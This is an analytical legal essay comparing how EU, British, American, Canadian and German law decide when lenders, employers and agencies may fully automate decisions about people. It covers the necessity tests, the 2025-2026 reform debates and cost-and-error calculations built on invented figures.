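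The Court also settled an old argument about the article's first words, which give people a "right not to be subject" to such decisions. It agreed with the Working Party that this is a prohibition, although companies could have read it as a right that applies only when somebody invokes it. The lender must therefore fit within an exception before it refuses anyone, whether or not the applicant complains.

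Violating the prohibition can lead to large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers whom they flagged for fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* also lists a breach of the duty to tell people how a company uses their data. Uber has appealed.

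Uber could have had people review these cases. Under the current law, that makes it harder for a company to explain why it automated them, and the reform would make it easier.

### The three exceptions

An organisation may take a solely automated decision if EU or national law authorises it, if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with that person. If the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

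The first exception is mainly for governments. A parliament can authorise automated tax or fraud checks, for example, as long as the law includes suitable safeguards. But a national law does not by itself make a system lawful. In the SCHUFA case, the Court doubted whether the German provision on credit scoring was compatible with the GDPR, and left the German judges to decide.

Under the consent exception, the GDPR requires people to consent freely, which they can hardly do if refusing means getting no loan. A lender that relies on consent will therefore usually need to offer a human decision to anyone who refuses. Having staff who can decide thus supports automation under this exception, whereas on a strict reading it rules out automation under the contract exception. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because few job applicants feel free to refuse.

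A lender or employer relying on the contract exception, or on consent, must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic of the system. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that considers them a trade secret must submit that claim to a regulator or court and cannot just refuse to answer. An Austrian court then gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

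These safeguards provide much of the hearing that Catherine Taylor needed when a background check wrongly flagged her, although they come after the decision. Lawmakers would not have given people a right to contest automated decisions made under the contract exception unless they expected some of those decisions to be lawful. Any reading of "necessary" that makes all of them unlawful is therefore probably wrong.

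### Necessary to decide, or necessary to automate?

The EU's 1995 data protection directive let a company take an automated decision "in the course of" entering into or performing a contract, provided it had granted the person's request or offered suitable safeguards. In the GDPR's version of this exception, "necessary for" replaced "in the course of". The change favours a stricter reading, since lawmakers could have kept the old wording if they had wanted the old rule.

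It is less clear what has to be necessary. A lender cannot make a loan without deciding to, so some decision is always necessary for the contract. If that is all the exception requires, the lender meets it easily, even if its staff could make the decision. But the exception concerns solely automated decisions. If the automation itself has to be necessary, the lender must explain why its staff cannot make the decision.

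The Working Party took the second view. It told organisations to show that this type of processing was necessary, which it would not be if another effective and less privacy-intrusive method could reach the same goal. This follows the logic of equally effective alternatives and leaves the same uncertainty about whether an alternative may cost more.

The guidelines illustrate the uncertainty with a popular employer that advertises a job and receives tens of thousands of applications. The employer may find that it is "not practically possible" to identify suitable candidates without first using software to sift out irrelevant applications. In that case, according to the Working Party, automated decisions may be necessary to draw up a shortlist.

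Suppose the employer receives 40,000 applications and a recruiter needs five minutes to read each one (both figures are invented). Reading them all would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two people working full-time for a year. If the employer wants a shortlist within a month, it needs about 24 recruiters. A large company could do either. "Not practically possible" must therefore mean something like "possible only at unreasonable cost or delay", so even the regulators' fairly strict guidelines give some weight to money and speed.

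The example implies that someone who applies to a small firm with 50 applicants has a strong claim that a person should read the application, but may have no such claim when applying to a famous company with 40,000. Yet any burden that a machine's decision places on the applicant is no lighter at the larger company. The example makes sense only if the burden on the employer also counts, which means the necessity test already involves some weighing.

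The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party in 2018, took a narrower approach in its 2019 guidelines on a related provision, Article 6 of the GDPR. That article lists the grounds on which an organisation may process personal data at all, and one of them is again necessity for a contract. The Board said that processing is not necessary if there are realistic, less intrusive alternatives, and that usefulness to the company is not enough. An online shop needs a customer's home address to deliver a parcel there, but not if the customer collects it from a pick-up point. The shop also does not need to profile the customer's tastes to sell a pair of shoes.

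The Board also recognized that a company might write its preferred technology into the contract, as it might into its stated aim. The Board therefore told companies to consider what an ordinary customer would understand the contract to be for, whatever the terms and conditions say.

### What the Court has meant by "necessary"

The looser reading relies on *Huber*, decided in 2008 under the old directive. Heinz Huber, an Austrian living in Germany, wanted Germany to delete his data from its central register of foreign nationals. The Court said that even if Germany's local population registers contained everything officials needed to apply the rules on residence, a central register could still be necessary if it helped them apply those rules more effectively. The central register could contain only the data needed for that purpose, and the German court had to check whether it met that condition.

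So a workable alternative does not always make the more intrusive option unnecessary. An organisation whose staff could decide can still cite *Huber* to argue that automation is necessary because software decides better. The case is less helpful to an organisation that only wants to save money, since the Court considered whether the register helped apply the law effectively, not what it cost to run. The Court also ruled out using the register to fight crime, because this treated foreigners differently from Germans, and said that statistics required only anonymous data.

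Cost did matter in *Schwarz*, a 2013 case about a German who refused to give fingerprints for a passport. The Court considered iris scanning as an alternative but noted that the technology was less advanced and significantly more expensive, which made it less suitable for general use. It upheld the fingerprint requirement. The judges did not say how much extra expense is too much, but they treated price as a reason to reject an alternative, much as the German court did when it rejected tougher enforcement in the construction industry.

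The more recent cases support the strict reading. In a 2023 judgment about Facebook's use of personal data, the Court said that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose and there are no workable, less intrusive alternatives. It applied that test again in January 2025 in *Mousse*, after an anti-discrimination association complained that the French national railway's website made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when they bought a ticket. The company wanted to address its customers politely, and the Court answered that it could use a gender-neutral greeting. The company also ran some night trains with carriages reserved for women, but that could not justify asking every passenger on every train.

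*Mousse* is probably the better guide to Article 22. It interprets almost the same words in the same regulation, and it concerns a private company dealing with its customers, whereas *Huber* and *Schwarz* concerned governments carrying out public tasks. The Court also generally reads exceptions to data protection rules narrowly. But *Mousse* was an easy case, because a railway can change "Dear Madam" to "Hello" at no cost and without losing ticket sales. The judges had no reason to say whether an alternative is still "workable" if the company would have to set up a new department.

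If the lender's staff make more errors than the system, the lender can use *Huber* to argue that the system does the job better. If the two are equally accurate, the lender gains only the savings, and it would struggle to convince a court that the staff who decided every application until now are not a workable alternative. A new lender that has never had loan officers is in a stronger position, which is uncomfortable because its applicants are no different.

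Even on the strict reading, the contract exception still covers some cases. A bank has to block a suspicious card payment within a second or so, which is too fast for human review. The employer with 40,000 applications may also qualify. The exception would fail mainly where an organisation could have people make the decisions but would prefer not to pay them.

### The Commission's amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the Digital Omnibus, a bill to amend several digital laws. It would rewrite the opening of Article 22 to list when solely automated decisions are allowed. Such a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

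That phrase would settle the ambiguity in favour of automation. The lender would have to show that it needs to decide whether to lend, but not that it needs software to do so. A bank still could not claim that it must predict a borrower's divorce to manage a savings account, because the contract requires no such decision, whether by a person or by software. But lenders must assess borrowers and employers must choose between candidates, so the decisions that matter most to people would usually meet the test.

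The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) presents the amendments as technical changes that would make compliance cheaper without changing the law's aims or lowering the protection of fundamental rights. The stated reason for amending Article 22 is greater legal certainty, and this reason has some merit. A lender currently has to choose between guidelines with a permissive example, a permissive judgment from 2008 and a strict one from 2025, and risks a very large fine if it chooses wrongly. This uncertainty may also lead companies to employ clerks to approve automated decisions without reviewing them, which adds expense without protecting anyone.

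However, lawmakers could have written an equally clear rule that automation is unnecessary whenever competent staff are available at reasonable cost. Certainty is a reason to have a clear rule, but the Commission still has to defend the one it chose. Calling the change technical does not justify it, because the rule determines whether some people get a human decision before they lose a loan or a job.

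EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects to the new phrase and also to the new structure, which it argues moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, similarly says the Commission wants to abandon a general ban and make automated decisions easier.

The structural objection is hard to assess because "forbidden unless A, B or C" and "allowed only if A, B or C" permit the same decisions. The wording would matter only in doubtful cases, since courts read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read a list of permissions more generously. The old wording also gives the individual a right, which helps an applicant in court more than a condition that the company has to meet. These advantages are real, but they matter less than the added phrase, which would change the result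 even if the Commission had left the rest of the article alone.

### A comparison between machines

To pass the bill, the Commission needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate. The governments disliked parts of the bill, and their first compromise, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), came out in February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of several major changes, including the one to Article 22.

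That same month, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, delivered a joint opinion on the bill. The governments' negotiators considered the opinion further when preparing a second compromise in April, according to an explanatory note from the Council of the European Union.

In a text of May 2026, the Council of the European Union (2026) kept the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but put the Commission's idea in recital 38, one of the numbered paragraphs in the law's preamble that explain its articles. Under this recital, the contract exception lets a company automate a decision even if a human could also take it. When there are "several equally effective automated processing solutions", the company should use the less intrusive one.

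The last sentence compares automated systems only with other automated systems, although it reads like a necessity test. Suppose the lender can choose between two equally accurate systems. One uses income, debts and missed payments, while the other also tracks where applicants shop. The lender has to choose the first. It would not matter if its loan officers could do equally well with the same three facts, because they are not an automated solution. The recital takes its method from constitutional law but leaves out the alternative most people would think of first, which is having a person decide.

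In the lender's calculation, the recital sets v, the weight of a claim to a human decision, at zero for this exception, as Volokh would. But even someone who cares only about results should object to the recital, because it doesn't compare the system's results with those of the staff. Suppose the staff make errors in only 5% of cases and the system still makes them in 10% (again, invented figures). The extra errors cost $25 a decision and automation saves $20, so automating loses $5 each time, even with v and k at zero. The system therefore fails the efficiency standard, but the recital doesn't count the better human alternative against it.

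Other parts of the GDPR would cover some of these cases. The Court said in the SCHUFA judgment that automated decisions must also satisfy the regulation's general principles, such as fairness and accuracy, and have a lawful ground under Article 6. If the lender relies on the contract ground, *Mousse* requires that there be no workable, less intrusive alternative. An applicant could argue that having a loan officer decide is such an alternative, even if Article 22 does not require the lender to consider it. The lender would answer that Article 6 concerns which data it processes, not who reads them, and that recital 38 shows what the lawmakers intended. It is hard to say who would win. The Court must also interpret the GDPR in line with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which allows limits on rights only where they are necessary and proportionate, and a recital cannot override that requirement.

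Putting the explanation in a recital also makes it weaker. The Court uses recitals to resolve ambiguities, but a recital cannot override an article. "Necessary" is ambiguous enough that recital 38 would probably have a good deal of influence. Still, a judge who thought the article plainly required a comparison with human decision-makers could disregard the recital. That would be much harder if the explanation were in the article.

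Supporters of the reform have noticed the general pattern. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complains that the Council is cutting the law's text while expanding its recitals, which gives more interpretive power to the regulators whose "maximalist readings" made reform necessary. Barczentewicz is associated with the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that sent the Commission its own comments on the bill. The complaint concerns the whole reform, but it applies well to Article 22. Anyone who wants companies to have a clear permission to rely on should prefer the Commission's version to a hint in the recitals, though defenders of the human alternative should want neither.

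### Cheaper compliance or weaker rights

Businesses lobbying on the Omnibus welcomed the clarification that automation is allowed even where a person could decide. More broadly, BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* argued that overlapping and contradictory rules create needless expense and hold back innovation. The statement came from a coalition of technology, medical device and small business associations, which urged governments not to weaken the bill. Their argument is fair about some EU law, but it does not show that having a person decide is a needless expense. A better argument for their side is that Article 22's safeguards would still let an unhappy applicant ask for a human.

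That argument depends on the safeguards working, and the labour groups have a strong reply on this point. People can't contest an automated decision unless they know about it. Rijo notes that most find out through the right of access, which lets them ask a company what data it holds about them and how it uses that data. The same Omnibus would make it easier for companies to refuse access requests they consider abusive, and would reduce what they must tell people unprompted. AK Europa warns that people who lack information will find it harder to exercise their other rights. If the law lets companies move human review from before a decision to after it, it seems unwise to also make the decision harder to discover.

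The Council's May text answers part of this criticism. Its exemption from the duty to inform people is meant for simple, low-risk relationships, such as that between a craftsman and a client, and does not extend to employment. But the worry about access requests remains. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. The report adds that the Commission proposed the Omnibus without a comprehensive impact assessment. That makes it hard for either side to say how many human decisions the change to Article 22 would replace, or how many errors it would prevent or cause.

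The dispute also looks different for workers than for borrowers. An applicant refused by one lender's system can usually try another lender, though perhaps not if all the lenders use the same credit score. A driver whose account is suddenly deactivated loses income while waiting for a human to reconsider, and a later review may restore the account but not necessarily the lost income. The need for review before the decision therefore depends on how much harm the delay does, but neither the Commission's phrase nor recital 38 distinguishes between cases on that basis.

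### Where the reform stands

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The arguments Rudl describes between the governments were mostly about cookie banners and the use of personal data to train AI. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, highlights the decision to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. The May wording of Recital 38 came from a working draft and can still change until the governments and Parliament agree on a final law.

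Parliament has further to go, as its political groups were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb analysed over 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy proposed by members for its *Ranking*, which grades members by whether they would strengthen or reduce people's privacy. Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the governments.

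Until a new law takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies, including the prohibition as the Court read it in the SCHUFA case. The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement action in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. Recruitment is also where the Working Party was most lenient, so an employer that relies on its example of the flooded inbox should probably start recording how many applications it receives and how long a person would need to read them.

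## What do other legal systems ask before a decision is automated?

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the European Union, but has since relaxed it further than the Commission proposes to. British companies no longer need to show that most solely automated decisions are necessary, as long as anyone affected can have a person review the decision afterwards. American discrimination law applies equally to decisions made by people and by machines, and a company has to justify its criteria only once someone shows that they disadvantage a protected group. Canadian government departments must say before they launch a system whether they considered doing without it. German authorities generally may not fully automate decisions that involve discretion.

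### Britain's permission with safeguards

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation may now take a solely automated decision with serious effects if it tells the person about the decision and lets them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

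The old conditions still apply to especially sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or trade union membership. An organisation that bases a decision even partly on such data needs explicit consent. Without consent, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be either authorised by law or necessary for a contract. These conditions don't apply to the lender's system if it uses only income, debts and missed payments. They may apply if it reads applicants' bank statements, which can reveal payments to a clinic or a union.

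Article 22D lets ministers decide, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful human involvement. They can also add to the four safeguards but cannot remove any. A minister could still weaken the system by declaring that a quick sign-off counts as meaningful, because the safeguards would then no longer apply to decisions made that way.

### How necessity returns

Every organisation still needs a lawful basis under Article 6 for using personal data, and most of the bases require the use to be necessary. In the EU, it is doubtful whether this obliges a lender to consider having its staff decide. Draft guidance published in March 2026 by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), favours the applicant. *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026) says that automated decision-making (ADM) need not be absolutely essential, but that it is not necessary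 if the organisation can reasonably achieve its purpose by less intrusive means. The guidance accepts that greater consistency and speed are real benefits, but says they are "not enough on their own".

This seems to restore much of what Parliament removed. If the lender's staff are as accurate as the system, the lender's main reasons for automating are speed and savings, which would not be enough.

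The guidance then gives an example that conflicts with this. An employer expects so many applications that reading them would take significant time and resources. The employer concludes that software is a reasonable way to choose whom to interview, and that it may also be faster and more consistent. Apart from the volume of applications, these reasons are ones the ICO has just called insufficient. The employer in the EU regulators' example had tens of thousands of applications. Here a "high volume" is enough, although the employer must still weigh the effect on applicants.

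The draft holds public authorities to a stricter standard. In its example, an authority checks that it has no other reasonable or less intrusive way to do its job. Williams writes in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* that, under the old rules, an authority relying wholly on automation needed a specific legal basis that included protections for the people affected. Authorities now have more freedom than that, but less than the employer the draft describes. The difference makes sense because people claiming benefits can't go to a competing office.

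Britain's new law creates a list of pre-approved purposes, called recognised legitimate interests, for which organisations may use data without assessing the effect on people. Article 22B forbids solely automated decisions on that basis. Lawmakers apparently still wanted organisations to consider the people affected before automating, even though they no longer wanted a general prohibition. This is the best reply to a company that could object that Parliament deliberately dropped the necessity condition and that a regulator may not bring it back through another article.

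The matter is unsettled. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026. *AdTech 3.0*, its November 2026 report on online advertising, still describes the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### What the safeguards are worth to an applicant

A decision made by software is still solely automated if a person reviews it only after a complaint. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit limits, with a person looking at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The decisions would still be solely automated if the bank also made occasional spot checks.

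If a lender's system refuses a loan, the applicant needs to know which data it used, what period they covered and which risk factors it found, according to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). A general description of the system is not enough. Whoever reviews the refusal should have all the information the system used, consider any new evidence and have the authority to change the outcome. The lender has a month to respond, or three if the case is complex, and in that time someone buying a house may lose it to another buyer.

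Suppose the lender refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 applicants a year, 5% of those refused ask for a review, and each review takes an hour (all invented figures). The reviews take only 150 hours a year, about a month's work for one person, but nobody looks at the other 2,850 refusals. If one refusal in ten is wrong, and people wrongly refused are no more likely to ask for a review than the others, 285 wrong refusals stand. The draft guidance partly addresses this by telling organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may reveal a fault that also affected people who never asked for a review. But a lender with 150 reviews a year may take a while to notice a modest fault.

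The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, gives some idea of how many organisations the rules affect. In 2024, only 1% of British businesses that handled digital personal data reported using automated decision-making, though 10% of large ones did. In finance, 75% of firms used AI, and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decisions, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Most of these applications therefore probably involved a person in some way, and the safeguards apply only where that involvement is not meaningful.

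The same assessment reports that 91% of British adults have concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human involvement, but this figure doesn't measure how much accuracy or speed they would give up to have a person decide. The assessment estimates only the effects that the guidance adds to those of the Act, so we can't tell from it whether dropping the necessity condition did more good than harm.

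### Validity despite automation

A legal system that permits automation must also decide whether automated decisions are binding. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2022), in *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU*, proposes that no decision should lose its legal effect solely because it is automated. She wrote the principles for the European Law Institute, an independent organisation that recommends legal reforms, so they are not law.

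Under a 2005 United Nations convention, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the automated messages that formed it. Without such a rule, a shop could back out of a sale it regretted because only its website had accepted the order. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell extends the rule from electronic commerce to other decisions. For example, if software shortlists bidders for a public contract according to lawful criteria, the shortlist has the same effect as one drawn up by officials.

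This extension needs more defence than the original rule, because a shopper who buys from a website has chosen to deal with a machine, whereas a loan applicant may have had no other option. But the principle also protects applicants, since a lender can't disown a loan approved by its system just because no employee saw the approval.

The principle leaves some room for a necessity test, because it allows special rules on automation, including human review of serious decisions, and penalties for organisations that break them. It mainly rules out treating a decision as void just because a machine made it. This matters little to a refused borrower, because cancelling the refusal would not give her a loan. It matters more to a driver whose account a platform has closed, because cancelling that decision would let the driver work again.

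### American law tests the criterion

American law also has a necessity test, but it concerns how an organisation chooses between people, not whether software does the choosing. It dates from the US Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power, an electricity company, had confined its Black employees at a North Carolina plant to the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the plant. When the Civil Rights Act of 1964 made this illegal, the company required a high school diploma for transfers out of the department. New recruits for the better jobs needed a diploma and also had to pass two aptitude tests. According to census figures, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

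The Court held that an employer can break the law without intending to discriminate. If a requirement excludes far more Black applicants than white ones, the employer has to show that it is related to the job. Duke Power could not show this, because white employees hired before it required diplomas were still doing the work well. The company's earlier practice was therefore evidence against requiring diplomas, but the result would have been the same whether a manager or a computer had checked for them.

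The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote the test into employment law, in three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. If she can't separate the elements of the employer's process, she may challenge the process as a whole, which is useful against software that combines hundreds of facts into one score.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
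3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant wins if she can show that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less harm to the group, and the employer refuses to adopt it.

The third step resembles the search for an equally effective alternative in constitutional law, and it raises the same question of whether cost counts. In 1989, the Supreme Court said that an alternative's cost is relevant to whether it is equally effective. Congress disliked other parts of that judgment, and the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before the judgment. But four justices, one short of a majority, had already said the same about cost in 1988. Congress therefore left the question open, as the German and European courts largely have.

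The 1988 case also means that an employer can't avoid disparate impact claims by replacing software with people. Clara Watson, a Black bank teller in Fort Worth, Texas, applied for four promotions and lost each to a white colleague. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' judgement. The Court held that people can challenge such judgements for disparate impact just as they can challenge a written test.

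### When the alternative is another algorithm

In an invented example, the lender's system approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, while its staff approve 60% and 38%. A second system, which leaves out how long someone has lived at their address, approves 60% and 52% and predicts repayment equally well. As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. The approval rate for Black applicants is 70% of the rate for white applicants under the original system, 63% under the staff and 87% under the second system.

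A European necessity test could lead the lender to return the decisions to its staff. American law would lead it to use the second system, because the staff's decisions disadvantage Black applicants even more. If the staff's approval rates had been 60% and 52%, with equally good results, the staff could have been the alternative, but only because their decisions would have been less unequal. Under the American approach, v, the weight of a claim to a human decision, is zero.

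A system that makes twice as many mistakes as the staff passes the disparate impact test if those mistakes are spread evenly across every protected group. But unlike Article 22, the test covers software that only assists a person. An applicant can challenge the score on a loan officer's screen without first proving that the officer failed to read her file.

### Where American enforcement stands

Credit has its own statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements it, had referred to an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. The regulation's official commentary gave the example of a bank that requires a minimum income for an overdraft. This rule might exclude more women than men, but the bank could probably keep it if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness. In general, a lender had to show a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably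 meet as well by means with less unequal effects.

The federal government has now largely abandoned this approach. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending, proposed removing the effects test. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the bureau published the final rule, largely unchanged, in April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July.

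Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped looking for disparate impact and was concentrating on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence will be rare when software refuses a loan, because a lender can choose every variable in good faith and still produce very unequal results. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, ended its own disparate-impact enforcement in August.

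According to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, the CFPB argues that the credit statute, unlike some other discrimination laws, contains no wording that provides for disparate impact. This argument is serious because Congress wrote the three steps into employment law in 1991 and did nothing similar for credit. NCLC answers that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently taken the opposite view for 50 years. Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

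*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the civil rights organisation National Urban League and an association of community developers challenged the rule in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, with NCLC among their lawyers. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

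An executive order can't repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue under the 1991 Act. Home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 covers disparate impact. But an individual applicant rarely has the data to show that a system disadvantages a group, let alone to build a better system. A regulator could demand the data and a search for alternatives. Without federal enforcement, the third step will therefore matter much less, even where it remains law.

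### Considering alternatives before building

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to consider alternatives much earlier. It has applied since 2019 and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before deploying a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has about a hundred questions, and publish the results.

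The questionnaire covers the department's reasons for automating, such as a backlog of cases, better decisions or lower costs. The department must also say whether it considered non-automated processes, why it preferred automation and what would happen if it didn't deploy the system. This is close to asking whether people could do the task, but the directive does not make automation depend on the answer, so a department could write that its staff could handle the cases at greater expense and still deploy the system.

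The answers to the risk questions produce a score, as a percentage of the maximum, which puts the system in one of four levels. A system that scores 50% or less (levels I and II) may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision if the score is higher (levels III and IV). Having considered alternatives changes the score only a little, since it depends far more on factors such as the effects of the decision and the data behind it.

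Precautions can also lower the score. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for measures such as testing and consultation, the questionnaire reduces the system's risk score by 15%. A system that scores 55% then falls from level III to level II, and the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. There is a case for rewarding careful departments this way, since the precautions make errors less likely. But they don't help someone who objects that no person decided her case, so the reduction is easier to defend on Huq's view than on Tasioulas's.

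The US government briefly had a somewhat stronger rule for its own agencies. In March 2024, the White House's budget office issued a memorandum covering AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to document the expected benefit, and if they could not measure it, they had to explain why AI suited the task better than other approaches. They were not supposed to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. When a system affected people's rights, agencies also had to let them opt out and use a human alternative where practicable, with exceptions for purposes such as detecting fraud.

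This held the agency to an efficiency standard and gave the individual a choice. The agency did not have to prove that it needed AI, but someone who wanted a person to decide could often ask for one. The choice mattered only if the agency kept enough competent staff to offer it.

A new memorandum replaced this one in April 2025, under the next administration. It put the most consequential systems into a single "high-impact" category. It kept the requirements for testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, but dropped the duty to offer an opt-out. As in Britain, the person affected can now count on human review mainly after the decision.

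### Germany's exclusion of discretion

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An official has discretion when the law allows but does not require her to do something, such as grant an exemption. She has a margin of judgement when the law leaves an assessment largely to the authority, such as whether a candidate is suited to the civil service. She has neither when the law requires that everyone who meets certain conditions receive a payment.

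The rule fits the idea that the value of a human decision depends on how much room there is for judgement, but section 35a turns this difference of degree into a sharp line. It can permit automating a tax bill for a million euros but not the waiver of a ten-euro fee if the official has a choice. The error rates of officials and software are irrelevant, so an authority can't automate a discretionary decision under this section even if its officials decide it badly.

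German tax law lets tax offices issue fully automated assessments when there is no reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by explaining her circumstances in a free-text field on the return, which an official then has to deal with. The field helps catch unusual cases and gives the taxpayer a hearing before the decision. It adds little work for the office because most people leave it blank. A similar field would have helped Catherine Taylor only if she had known that the background check had confused her with someone else.

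Section 35a is also easier to avoid than it looks. It is ordinary legislation, so the legislature can permit more automation in a particular field. The equivalent provision for social benefits does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. An authority might also write detailed internal rules on how its officials should use their discretion, then argue that they have none left. Lawyers disagree about whether an authority can make a decision eligible for automation this way.

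### The lender under each rule

Suppose the lender's staff and its system each make errors in 10% of cases, and automation would save $200,000 a year. The Canadian, German and US agency rules do not apply to private lenders, so for those three the example assumes the lender is a public loan programme.

| Rule | Condition for automating | Does it matter that the staff do equally well? |
|---|---|---|
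| Britain, Articles 22A to 22D | The safeguards and a lawful basis | Not under these articles, but probably under the draft guidance on Article 6 |
| US disparate impact law | None in advance | Only if the staff's decisions disadvantage a protected group less |
| Canada's directive | A published assessment, and a human final decision above 50% | The programme must consider it but may still prefer software |
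| US memorandum of 2024 (since replaced) | Benefits that meaningfully outweigh the risks | It weakens the case for AI, but savings also count |
| Germany, section 35a | A law that permits it, and no discretion or margin of judgement | No |

Under German law, whether lending decisions can be automated depends on how the loan programme works. An office that must lend to every student below a certain income could automate its decisions if a law allowed it, but a development bank that judges whether a business is promising could not.

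If the staff's error rate falls to 8%, the system makes 200 more mistakes a year than they would. That strengthens an applicant's case under the British draft guidance, because the staff are now more accurate than the system as well as less intrusive. The lower error rate makes no difference under section 35a, nor does it under American discrimination law if the system's extra mistakes fall evenly across groups.

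The rules also differ in who has to produce the comparison. The British lender writes its own assessment and need not publish it, so an applicant may never learn that the staff were better. An American applicant has to find the better alternative herself, which usually requires data that only the lender holds. The Canadian programme has to publish its reasons for preferring software. The reasons may be poor, but journalists, unions and rejected applicants can read them and ask how well the staff were doing.

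## What happened when lenders automated?

Most organisations don't know how well their staff make decisions, so arguments about automation usually rely on guesses about human performance. Lending is the best exception, because trained people decided loans for generations and could have continued, some lenders have used people and software side by side, and it is easy to see whether a borrower repaid. Studies of lending can replace some of the invented figures in the lender's calculation with real ones, although they measure lenders' profits much better than applicants' losses.

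### Mortgages in the 1990s

Underwriting means deciding whether a borrower is a good enough risk. In 1995, Freddie Mac, a government-chartered company that buys mortgages from American lenders, launched Loan Prospector, the first system to underwrite home loans with a statistical model. Fannie Mae, a similar company, soon followed with Desktop Underwriter. By 2002, about two-thirds of American home mortgages went through one of these systems or a lender's own, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). Under the old manual rules, a single serious problem often disqualified an applicant, but a statistical model could weigh it against the applicant's strengths.

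Automation also saved money. Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002) describes a Fannie Mae study in which retail lenders reported saving about $1,300 a loan by using automated underwriting at the point of sale. The true saving may have been smaller, because Fannie Mae was promoting its own software and the lenders supplied the figures.

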